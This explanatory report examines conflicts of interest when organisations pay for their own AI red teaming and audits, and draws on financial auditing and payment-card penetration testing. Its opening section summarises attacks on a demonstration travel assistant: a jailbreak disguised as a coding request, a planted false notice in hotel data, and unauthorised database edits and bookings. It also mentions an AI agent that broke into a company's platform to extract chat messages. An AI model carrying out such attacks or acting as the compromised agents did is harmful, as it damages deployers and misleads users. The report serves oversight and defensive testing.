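# Conflicts of interest when deployers pay for their own AI security testing

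## How AI security testing is bought and where the payer has influence

AI security testing means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to learn how an outsider could make it leak data, break its own rules or cause harm. Much of this work is called AI red teaming. The term came from cybersecurity and, before that, from military war games in which a "red team" played the enemy, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Some organisations test with their own staff. Others choose and pay a specialist firm, then show the result to customers, insurers or regulators who had no part in the purchase. This creates a conflict of interest, because the tester depends for income on the organisation whose system it examines. Auditors and credit rating agencies have worked under the same kind of arrangement for decades.

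A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system into use, such as a bank with a customer chatbot. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and it is also a deployer if it releases that model itself. A tester is any outside person or firm that examines the system, whether they are called a red teamer, auditor, assessor or evaluator. The client, usually the deployer, hires the tester and owns the system being tested. A relying party is anyone who acts on the result without having commissioned the test, such as a customer who signs a contract because the report looked good.

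Accounting has the same three roles under different names. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the users, and notes that the responsible party, the users or both together may hire the practitioner. It is therefore common, but not necessary, for the examined party to pay for an outside examination.

### What a tester looks at

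*Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from the actuarial and consulting firm Milliman, gives a worked example in which DeepKeep, an Israeli AI security company, attacked a fictional travel assistant that Milliman had built for holidays in Cornwall. The assistant combines a language model with written instructions that confine it to travel, retrieved data such as hotel records and weather reports, and tools for making bookings and changing a database.

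Each part gives an attacker a way in. The assistant refused when Milliman's staff asked outright for a boeuf bourguignon recipe, but complied when they asked for a Python script that linked a hotel booking to a calendar and included a function returning the recipe. In another trial, they planted a fake official notice in one hotel's database entry saying that its rivals had lost their licences, and the assistant repeated this as fact to a later user who had typed nothing suspicious. DeepKeep's exercise also reached the tools, and the assistant inserted fake records, added a column to the hotel table and confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised.

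A test of the model alone would have missed the planted notice and the altered table. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) points out that a well-tested model from an outside supplier does not secure the system around it, and advises testing the whole system. But CSET, drawing on a December 2024 workshop, reported that most exercises covered individual models in isolation. OWASP, a nonprofit whose security standards much of the software industry uses, goes further for agents (AI systems that take actions). Its *AI security testing* sets out four layers to attack: the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure, and messages between agents. It also asks testers to report any threat category they left untested as a finding.

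Language models also give varying answers to the same input, so an attack that fails today may work tomorrow. OWASP therefore wants success rates instead of a single pass or fail. If an attack succeeds one time in 20 and tries are independent, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it, and one who tries it 20 times still has about a 36% chance. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 60 tries. Repetition takes time and money, and a reader told only that "no attack succeeded" can't know how many times each attack was tried.

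### Penetration tests, attestations and certificates

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within agreed limits, to find flaws in software, networks and access controls. AI red teaming adds attacks in ordinary language, and its methods are less settled. Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester then at Google DeepMind, compared the two at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He said that penetration testing has standard rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, whereas his own disclosures of AI flaws were ad hoc. The meaning of "red teaming" has also changed. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, says that in older security usage it meant a wider exercise than a penetration test that also covered an organisation's people and procedures;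 for generative AI it mostly means prompting a model until it misbehaves.

A deployer usually needs both kinds of test. According to Milliman, an autonomous AI agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform in February 2026 and extracted 46.5 million chat messages. It used SQL injection, an old technique in which the attacker hides database commands in a text field. A tester hired to test only prompts would have had no reason to look for that flaw.

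In an attestation, an accountant assesses a client's statement about its own controls against stated criteria and signs an opinion on it, as in the SOC 2 reports that many software companies show to customers. The accountant must be independent. Accountants also sell a more limited service called agreed-upon procedures, which ICAEW's *The Need for Assurance*, an older handbook, describes. The client agrees the tests in advance, and the accountant, who need not be independent, reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. Only the parties that agreed the tests may use the report, since others may misread it. A commissioned red-team exercise is much like this, but the accountants' restrictions bind a security firm only if its contract or a scheme it has joined imposes them.

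Certification is a statement that a system or organisation meets a published standard, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents. It is easily confused with accreditation, in which a body checks a tester's competence and impartiality and approves the tester. A certificate reduces an examination to a pass, which red teaming supports poorly because it can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. CSET describes red-teaming results as a snapshot under specific conditions and warns against treating them as an assurance of safety.

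### Who sells and who asks

Sellers range from consultancies to automated testing platforms, and many buyers cannot tell which can test a real system and which only run a packaged set of prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (February 2026). The article covers OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a guide for the heads of security, security architects, governance teams and procurement staff who buy this testing. The guide's warning signs include stock attack libraries that vendors pass off as original work and promises of complete coverage at one click. A relying party who sees only a summary is in a worse position than these buyers to judge the testing.

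Several sellers, including DeepKeep, offer protection along with testing. NeuralTrust (2026), which sells security software for AI agents, announced in July that it had contributed to OWASP's new red-teaming manual and that the appendix features one of NeuralTrust's attack techniques. The industry is small enough that vendors help write the methods buyers will use to judge them.

The manual provides for reports to the client's own executives, engineers and compliance staff. Demand for results from outside the client is harder to measure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose what adversarial testing they do, as Singh and colleagues note, but this requirement applies to few deployers. Customers and insurers can make a test a condition of doing business, but it is unclear how often they do so for AI systems.

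### One purchase from start to finish

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide divides a testing exercise into fifteen steps, which show where the client has influence. The managers who build and run the system, or the company's security department, propose the exercise with an estimate of its cost, and senior management decides whether to approve it. The system's managers then allocate the budget and, if the company lacks the staff, hire an outside firm. Under the guide, whoever plans the attacks must be independent of those managers. A firm that they chose and pay is independent in that it does not report to them as an employee, which may or may not be enough.

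The client and the security testers next agree on the scope, which the testers write into the rules of engagement. NIST, the US standards agency, defines these in *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* as detailed guidelines and constraints that are settled before the test starts and authorise the testers to attack. Budget, release date and the client's appetite for risk all influence the scope from the beginning. OWASP, for example, advises testers to set aside attacks whose success the organisation would accept anyway. That is sensible for a company spending its own money on its own problems, but a customer with a lower tolerance for the same risk would want to know which attacks were left out.

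The client controls much of the tester's access. It issues accounts, keys and logs, and decides whether the attack runs on the live system or on a copy, where results may differ. In black-box testing, the tester knows nothing of the system's internals; in white-box testing, it has the design and specifications; grey-box testing falls between. But a deployer that rents a commercial model can normally offer only black-box access to that component. DeepKeep had only the travel assistant's public address, not its code. It tested whether the assistant kept to Cornwall, followed its own rules and kept internal information private.

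Testing can combine automated tools, AI agents and people. DeepKeep ran an automated attacker at scale and left the trickier conversations, which build up over several turns, to its researchers. The tester then drafts a report, and the system's managers review it for factual errors. This review is an ordinary courtesy and catches real mistakes, but it also gives the client a chance to argue that a serious flaw is minor.

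Under the Japan AI Safety Institute's procedure, the client's own managers write the final report after the draft, using the tester's report and adding their view of likelihood and business impact. They then plan the repairs, and a retest follows "if necessary". OWASP makes the retest a regular step.

Finally, the client decides whether to release the full report, a summary letter, a badge, or nothing. Secrecy can be justified because a detailed report can show attackers how to exploit the system. Milliman published DeepKeep's nine findings, along with the verdict that the assistant was not fit for production. Publishing them carried little risk for Milliman because the assistant was a demonstration with no customers.

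### Scope, rigor and reported findings

A payer might affect a test's scope, its rigor and which findings are reported. Scope is the systems, attack types, access and time that the test covers. Rigor is how hard and how competently the tester looks within that scope. Reported findings are what reaches the reader, which may be less than the tester found. A careful reader can spot a narrow scope if the report states it. Low rigor is much harder to see, because a thorough test of a sound system and a lazy test of a weak one can both lead to a report with no findings. Nobody outside can detect an omitted finding unless somebody compares the published version with the draft.

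The payer can influence these in five ways. One is selection. Before testing begins, a client can choose the firm with the gentlest reputation or the lowest price, so the result can be mild even if the tester doesn't bend its judgment. The client can also choose the most aggressive firm it can find. Repeat fees are another influence, because they give a tester reason to think about next year's contract while it writes this year's report. ICAEW describes a related worry, the "familiarity threat", which grows when the same senior staff examine the same client for a long time.

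Selling other services can bias a tester in either direction. A firm that hopes to win a large consulting account has a motive to be lenient, while one that sells defences has a motive to find problems. In Milliman's paper, DeepKeep found the assistant highly vulnerable, then supplied its own firewall for a trial at the point where user messages enter. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly stopped 4% of legitimate requests. The findings seem real, and Milliman itself warns that a check at that single point would not catch a poisoned database record, but the same company found the weaknesses and supplied the defence. Self-review is also a concern, because a practitioner who advises a client on preparing for an examination and later carries it out may end up judging their own work, as the accountancy body ICAEW cautions.

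Even a determined tester can find only what their access allows. A client that controls publication decides who learns of the findings, and can commission two tests and show only one, or show the retest without the original.

### Testing for oneself and testing for others

Whether a client would want to use any of these forms of influence depends on why it is buying the test. A company that tests for its own use wants to find its system's flaws, because an attacker may find any that the tester misses. A long list of findings is therefore good value, and a lenient tester is a waste of money. If a company is testing to satisfy relying parties, it gains from a clean report, since a serious finding may delay a sale or prompt questions from a regulator. It benefits most when a tester with a good reputation finds little.

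In accounting, ICAEW's *The five elements* counts an engagement as assurance only if the report has at least one intended user other than the party responsible for the subject matter. Security testing has no equivalent rule. In the US government's standard guide to the subject, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) list both finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as uses of the same techniques.

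Suppose a software company is about to launch a support agent. Its head of security wants to know what is wrong before launch. Its head of sales has a bank waiting to sign, and the bank has asked for evidence of an independent test. The company buys one test for both purposes. The tester finds twelve flaws, and the company repairs nine and asks for a retest of only those nine, which the agent passes. The bank receives a two-page letter with the tester's name and a statement that all retested issues are closed. The letter is accurate, and the agent is safer than before. But three flaws remain, which may or may not be trivial, and the bank cannot tell from the letter that they exist.

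## Four views on whether client-paid testing can be trusted

The bank in that example can respond to the two-page letter in several ways. It can insist that someone other than the software company pick the tester. It can accept the company's choice and ask whether the tester follows professional rules on conflicts of interest. It can ask who will pay if the agent fails, or ask for permission to run its own attacks on the agent and publish the results. These requests reflect different views of what makes a test trustworthy, and each view has supporters in the debate over AI oversight. Most supporters are thinking of "frontier" developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Their arguments often, but not always, apply to a company with a customer chatbot.

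### The client should neither choose nor pay the tester

Several American proposals would give much of AI oversight to independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify that developers meet safety goals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives since July, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five. Under these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its own certifier. The Institute for Law and AI calls this a key design flaw in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

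The argument applies even to honest testers, because AI testing requires many judgments about when to stop looking, whether an attack that works one time in 20 counts as a finding, and how severe to call it. The European think tank interface makes this point about companies that test their own models, whose discretion over method gives them ways to bias the outcome. An outside tester has the same discretion. If next year's income depends on the client, the tester may settle one doubtful point after another in the client's favour and sincerely believe that each decision was right.

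A client's freedom to choose its tester can bias results even when the tester's dependence on the client does not. Suppose a flaw is borderline, and half of all honest testers would call it serious while the other half would call it minor. A client that consults three of them, each judging independently, has a seven in eight chance of finding at least one who would call it minor. All three testers judged honestly, so a code of ethics for testers would not change the result. Over time, the more lenient firms also win more work.

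The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would therefore stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Its proposed federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The industry would still provide the money, but auditors would not rely on clients to hire them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that AI is a particular concern because many assessors are small firms, which can less easily afford to lose a customer.

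The organisations behind these proposals are mostly nonprofits and have no testing contracts to protect. Small assessors who struggle to win clients do have an interest, because the clearinghouse would bring them work. The proposal's supporters expect partisan influence on federal agencies to grow, and that influence could also affect a clearinghouse under federal oversight. A company that truly wants to find its flaws may also know better than a clearinghouse which attackers are good at breaking its kind of system.

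If this view is right, testers should find more problems, or rate them as more severe, when someone other than the client appoints and pays them, even if the testers and systems are otherwise alike. The difference should be largest where findings depend most on judgment and small where anyone can check them. It should also remain when the payment is disclosed, because disclosure does not remove the tester's dependence on the client.

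### Professional rules can make client payment workable

The usual precedent is financial auditing. Companies pay their own auditors, and investors still rely on the audits because auditors must follow rules and have their work inspected. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, applies this reasoning to AI. She runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, and was responding to an accord the White House released in September 2026. The accord calls on large AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

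In one of her examples, a firm agrees to a narrow scope, tests what it was asked to test and issues a favourable report on controls it had helped design. She recommends that firms disclose commercial relationships before work starts, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and, where appropriate, obtain accreditation. The client would still pay the firm under all of these remedies. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so stricter qualifications would bring it business and shut out some cheaper rivals. But Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market.

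*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed rules. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. His nearly 50 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of the AI Underwriting Company. Several of these organisations would gain work if audits became routine. Other co-authors come from the Institute for Law and AI and from Fathom, a nonprofit that backs the verification schemes the institute criticises. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

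They propose that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company. Others on the team may hold some if they disclose it, because so many experts own shares in AI companies that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. Audit firms should also keep assurance separate from consulting, and their pay should not depend on the result.

An audit firm should not rely on any one client for a "material" share of its revenue. Other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If all clients pay the same, a firm needs seven to keep each below 15% and eleven to keep each below 10%. There are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold. A firm that tests ordinary deployers' chatbots has far more potential clients, so it should find the usual limits easier to meet.

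People who move between an auditor and a company it audits would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. An oversight body modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American companies could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

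The paper also sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion. The cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
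| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the internals of key systems, company documents and staff interviews | Cooling-off periods, diversified revenue, disclosed contract terms | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any area | Payment from a source other than the audited company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

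At the first level, auditors largely accept the company's statements. At the second, they check most things directly but still assume that nobody is deceiving them. The leading proposal for professional rules lets the client pay at these two levels, which give modest assurance, but not at the third, which gives high assurance. Brundage and colleagues note that even an auditor on a fixed fee may think that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. They want progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but recommend none in particular because the evidence is limited.

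For now, they propose AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even AAL-1 assumes more access than many commercial testers have. DeepKeep, for example, attacked Milliman's travel assistant only through its public address.

The companies that would be audited describe outside testing more modestly. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists three uses for it. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for example by rerunning its tests or asking whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Robustness means examining the same safety claims with methods the assessor picks, including adversarial attacks. Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

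A conflict of interest does little harm when a developer hires a biologist to help design a test for its own use, because the developer is buying labour. It matters more when someone confirms a developer's safety claim for the public, because that role is closer to an auditor's. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the clients for this kind of testing, says that outside assessment complements internal work rather than replacing it, and that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they think most useful. This may be efficient, but it leaves the client in charge of scope.

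Many of the institutions that this view relies on do not exist yet. In *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute found that AI assurance was fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, wants professional associations that vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members who break the rules. The term "third-party" is also used loosely. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed an assessment method for outsiders to use, with the aim of preventing conflicts of interest. They define an outsider as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which would include a colleague from another department or a firm that the team chose and paid. They tried the method on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool and found problems in both, but did not examine whether outsiders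 judge less leniently than insiders.

If the professional view is right, accredited testers with many clients and no consulting work should find more problems than testers without those safeguards, even though clients pay both. A second firm that repeats an accredited firm's test should reach much the same conclusions. Professional bodies should also sometimes expel members, because a scheme that has never disciplined anyone isn't looking for misconduct, unless its members are unusually good.

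### A tester with something to lose will be honest

A tester has less reason to please a client if it would lose more from a false clean report than the client pays. The loss could come from a ruined reputation, a lawsuit or an insurance claim. Under this view, no inspector has to judge the quality of each test, because the tester's self-interest is supposed to keep its reports accurate.

How well liability deters a tester from omitting flaws depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose a harsh report would cost the tester $150,000 in future fees. If there is a 2% chance that an omitted flaw leads to a breach that someone traces to the tester, the resulting loss has to exceed $7.5 million before an honest report is more profitable. If the chance is 20%, the loss only has to exceed $750,000. Better investigation of breaches can therefore deter omissions as much as larger penalties can. If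 a contract caps the tester's liability well below these sums, the tester has little reason beyond its reputation to be honest.

Insurance can avoid part of this problem, because an insurer pays when the client's system does harm, whether or not anyone can show that a tester was careless. The Institute for Law and AI argues that market incentives lead insurers to act as private regulators. Lower risk lets them win customers with cheaper premiums, and after they sell a policy, each accident they prevent saves them money. Car insurers, for example, run safety training and monitor how people drive. The institute proposes making liability insurance compulsory for AI developers, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose money if they get it wrong.

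This proposal has much in common with the demand that clients not pay their own testers. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural buyers of audits because insurers want to measure risk accurately. AIUC, the insurance start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, is trying a commercial version of the idea for AI agents. Insurers and certifiers would profit from compulsory cover, so they have a financial interest in recommending it.

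Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that any oversight regime gets its force from a legal framework that settles who is responsible for harm. Plaintiffs are already suing AI developers, but a developer's liability puts only indirect pressure on the tester. It gives the developer a reason to want good testing, unless a clean report from a lenient firm would serve as a defence in court.

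Experience with cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that insurers can reward honest testing. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' security. Insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it. With AI, they often cannot see which models a client runs or whether its claimed controls exist. Insurers that cannot check these things themselves would already need reliable test results to tell which testers are honest.

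Heavy liability can also drive testers away from the systems that most need testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less capital than developers or insurers, may turn down the riskiest systems. They think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. This view may therefore be stronger for a bank's chatbot, whose failures will be fairly familiar and affordable, than for the frontier models that most of the debate is about.

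If the threat of loss works, certified systems should cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones, and insurers should give discounts for some testers' reports and ignore others. Testing firms that passed systems that later failed should lose customers. Insurers should be willing to pay for tests themselves. If they accept whatever report the client sends, they are probably not relying on it much.

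### Access and freedom to publish matter more than payment

Some people worry less about who pays the tester than about whether the company can withhold a system or suppress a report. They argue that a well-paid tester who can examine everything and publish anything may be more useful to the public than a volunteer who can do neither. They also want more testers, including some that no company invited.

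In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter urging every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work. No frontier company should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find. These terms allow an ordinary flat fee. The Forum is an association of evaluation organisations, some of which would presumably supply the embedded evaluators.

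Independent researchers need less from a company, but they still need it not to punish them for testing. Stanford HAI pointed out in 2024 that people who find flaws in ordinary software have some legal protection and sometimes get a reward, while those who tested general-purpose AI had no comparable system. European rules provide for some outside testing. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act says that developers whose models could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

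Public bodies could also do the testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, so no developer can threaten its income. But it may still need a developer's cooperation to see a model before release, and government testers tend to concentrate on risks that matter to their own governments, which are unlikely to include a flaw in a retailer's refund agent.

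Publication is difficult because some evidence has to stay private. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post by Buck of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes assessments that give readers the facts from those that turn secret facts into a public verdict. Security penetration testing is the second kind, so readers have to trust the tester, whoever paid.

A tester without access can try to penalise secrecy by assuming the worst, but this can make its findings less credible. AI Lab Watch, a project that graded AI companies, at first gave Google a poor security score because it had disclosed little. Buck recounts that some people at Google DeepMind then thought the grades less credible. Pressure for openness may also affect a company's own testing. In the US government report *Independent Evaluations*, NTIA cautions that pressure to open internal evaluations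 to outsiders may work against rigorous self-examination.

The main objection is that an evaluator that needs access to a developer's future models to stay relevant has a reason to keep the developer happy, even if it isn't paid. Brundage and colleagues recognise this pressure. Buck says that Redwood mostly escapes it, because losing its official relationships with developers would be a setback but would not threaten its survival. Losing those relationships could threaten the survival of an organisation that only tests unreleased models.

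Evaluators may also receive money from sources other than their clients. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry through donors, foundations and staff who move back and forth. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, for missing pending job offers and donors' stakes in AI companies. In its invented example, the company an evaluator is assessing offers him a job at four times his salary. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Donors who fear AI may push an evaluator towards alarming findings, while donors who own shares in AI companies may prefer reassuring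 ones. Neither tie shows that a particular finding is wrong.

If this view is right, reports should become more critical as testers gain access and publication rights, and payment should make little difference once they have both. Evaluators who depend on a company for access should also be no gentler than those who do not. If they are gentler, refusing a fee removes only one form of dependence, because evaluators may still rely on the company for access.

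### Where the views part

Proponents of all four views accept that payment could influence a test, but they disagree about how much it does and which part of the test it affects. If payment mainly narrows the scope, standard contracts and a plain list of exclusions would help a lot, and the client could keep paying. Reduced rigor would be a worse problem because disclosure would not reveal it. If the bias enters after the testing, when the client decides which findings to release, the right to publish matters more than who pays.

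Simply comparing client-paid reports with other reports cannot show whether client-paid testing can be trusted, because the systems tested may differ. Companies with sound systems may hire demanding testers because they have little to fear, and those testers would then report fewer flaws despite their stricter testing. Regulators may send their own testers to companies they already suspect, which would make public testers appear stricter than they are. The most informative comparison would have similarly skilled testers, paid by different parties, test the same system.

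Whether the threat of loss is enough depends on how often a missed flaw does visible harm, whether anyone traces that harm to the flaw, and whether the tester or insurer can pay for the damage. People may discover a leaked customer database within weeks, but slight bias in a loan assistant may never lead to an event that anyone investigates.

The dispute over unpaid testers is partly about what counts as payment. Many nonprofit evaluators are independent if only fees count. But if access, future jobs and donors' investments also count, few people with the necessary skills are entirely independent, and the practical question is which ties change results enough to justify excluding someone.

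Choosing a reform is harder still because one that removes the conflict can leave a bad test in place. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even if the city had chosen and paid every auditor, the audits would have had the same narrow scope. The centre warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it accepts that outsiders could have fewer conflicts than a company's own staff, but adds that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

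## Whether the payer narrows what is tested: penetration testing and AI red teaming

New York's audits of hiring tools were narrow because legislators wrote the law that way. No law sets the scope of most commercial security testing, so the tester agrees on it with the client, who is paying. Penetration testers have worked this way for decades. The payment card industry is a well-documented case because its rules set out what a company must test, who may test it and how the company can legitimately reduce the scope.

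### How a client and a tester agree on limits

The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for companies that handle payment cards, describes how a client and tester typically negotiate a test in its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015). The client lists the systems to attack, and the council recommends going through the list with the tester in case something is missing. The client and tester then agree on rules of engagement, such as which hours the tester may work, how to treat old equipment that reacts badly to scanning, and how far to go after breaking in.

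The information and access a client provides at the start affect how much testing its money buys. If the client hands over network diagrams and user accounts, the tester can begin attacking at once. A black-box tester, who starts without them, has to spend paid time working out what the client could have told them, and the council considers such tests of little value for card security. A client that wanted a mild result could therefore withhold the diagrams while leaving every system in scope.

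The client and the tester also agree on what will end the test, such as the tester reaching restricted data or taking over a computer that administrators use. This protects the client from a tester who goes further than expected. But if the test stops at the first compromised computer, nobody learns what an attacker could have reached from there.

The council's suggested report includes a statement of scope and a separate statement of limitations, which records restrictions such as testing hours. Testers don't have to follow this outline, and the short letter that a customer sees may contain neither statement. For example, a letter may say "we found no critical vulnerabilities" without mentioning that the testers examined only the public website, over five nights. What counts as "critical" is also negotiable, so the council wants testers who change an industry-standard severity score to explain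 their reasoning.

### Legitimate limits and self-serving ones

Most limits on a test can be justified. A test can take weeks, and the tester can't attack from every part of a very large network, so the council accepts a sample that covers each type of barrier. A test during business hours could also stop a shop from taking payments. The client can offer an identical copy of the system instead, but the tester then needs to check that it is identical.

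Other companies own some of the equipment a client relies on, which can limit what is tested. The client may need its hosting provider's permission before a test, and the provider's own infrastructure may stay out of scope. Ownership is a weaker excuse for a narrow test than it was, because since 31 March 2025 the current card standard has required providers that host many customers on shared systems to give them either prompt access for their own tests or evidence that someone has done a comparable test.

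A deployer that rents a language model has a similar problem, and the rules are less settled. When many companies use a model through the same interface, a flaw in it affects the developer and every deployer. Nicholas Carlini, the former penetration tester, said it was unclear whom to tell about such a flaw, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A deployer might reasonably leave the model itself out of scope if it could neither authorise a full test nor fix what the tester found.

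A self-serving limit can look the same as a legitimate one. A company might exclude an old server because a scan could crash it, or because its engineers already know that the server has many security flaws. An outsider can at least ask whether the company offered a substitute, such as a copy of the server or a test at night, and whether the excluded part has caused trouble before. For example, the card rules don't require testers to try to trick employees, but the council suggests that companies write down why they left this out, particularly if they suffered such an attack in the past year.

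Outsiders can rarely establish why a client limited a test, so it is more useful to check whether the report states the limit. A company with a good reason for an exclusion has little to lose by stating it.

### Who must test card systems, and who may do it

The current rules are version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. The council invited comments on this version in June and July 2026, according to its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). The standard is meant for every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, or could affect its security, including shops, payment processors, banks and the technology companies that serve them.

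The card brands, such as Visa, and the banks that handle merchants' card payments, not the council, decide who has to prove compliance. The FTC (2016), the US consumer protection regulator, reported that the major card companies then required audits of businesses that processed more than a million card transactions a year. The parties that rely on the audit therefore demand it, and the audited company buys it. A deployer whose customer asks for a red-team report is in a similar position.

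Companies may need both an assessment against the whole standard, often by a Qualified Security Assessor (a firm the council has approved), and a penetration test. The standard requires penetration tests from both outside and inside the network at least once a year and after any significant change. The company must correct exploitable weaknesses according to the risk they pose, and the tester must then check the corrections.

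The penetration tester can be an outside firm or a qualified employee and does not need the council's approval, but the standard requires "organizational independence". It defines this as a structure that prevents a conflict of interest between the people who do the work and the people who assess it. Its example is an assessor who is separate from the managers of the systems being assessed. The definition covers reporting lines but not who pays. An employee from another department can meet it and, as worded, so could an outside firm that gets half its income from the client.

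The council's 2015 guidance adds that an outside firm assessing a company cannot also do the penetration test if the firm helped install, maintain or support the target systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors* (2021) sets stricter rules for approved assessors, who may not assess a company they control or have invested in, or exchange gifts for work. They must disclose in their report if the client uses a security product they make or manage. If they recommend their own product as a fix, they must also mention competing ones. These rules cover ownership, bribery and the sale of other services, but the assessor still depends on the client's fee.

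According to the standard, a penetration test also has no pass or fail, and one that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester rather than well on the client. The client's customers, if shown a letter with no findings, would probably take it as a sign of good security.

### Drawing the boundary around card data

Much of what testers examine depends on where the client draws the boundary of the cardholder data environment. This is the standard's term for the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, along with any system that has an unrestricted connection to them. Systems that could affect the security of card data, such as a server that checks employees' passwords, are also in scope.

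Suppose a retailer has 1,000 computers, of which 40 handle card data. If they all share one undivided network, all 1,000 are in scope. The retailer can instead put the 40 behind firewalls, which the industry calls segmentation. A computer outside the firewalls is then out of scope only if an attacker who took it over couldn't affect the security of the card data. The retailer might then need to examine perhaps 60 computers, including the original 40 and those that run the firewalls and logins.

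Segmentation cuts the bill, and the council strongly recommends it. If it works, it also makes the retailer safer, because an intruder who gets into a marketing laptop can't move on to the card systems. So a client can narrow the scope for selfish reasons and still improve security. The danger is that the network diagram shows a barrier that doesn't exist. Attackers have often reached card data from networks that a company believed were isolated.

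If a company uses segmentation to shrink its scope, the standard requires it to have a tester try to get across the barrier at least once a year, or every six months if the company is a service provider. The company must also confirm its scope and keep records of how it decided, and the assessor must check that the boundary is accurate.

This safeguard seems good, but it depends partly on what the client discloses. The 2015 guidance lets each company define its own "critical systems" and judge whether a change is significant enough to need a new test. The tester may never hear about a forgotten server, although the council notes that internal tests sometimes find systems nobody knew about. And because the standard exists to protect card data, a company could meet it without anyone testing the database that holds its customers' medical or employment records.

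### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, announced in January 2009 that intruders had stolen card data from its network. Prosecutors later charged Albert Gonzalez and others with taking more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies. Assessors had found Heartland compliant with the card standard before the breach, and its chief executive publicly blamed them afterwards. Heartland said the intruders got in through a web page on its corporate network and took months to reach its payment systems. A test confined to the payment systems would miss this kind of route, but Heartland's account doesn't establish that its assessors missed it because of the scope, let alone because of who paid them.

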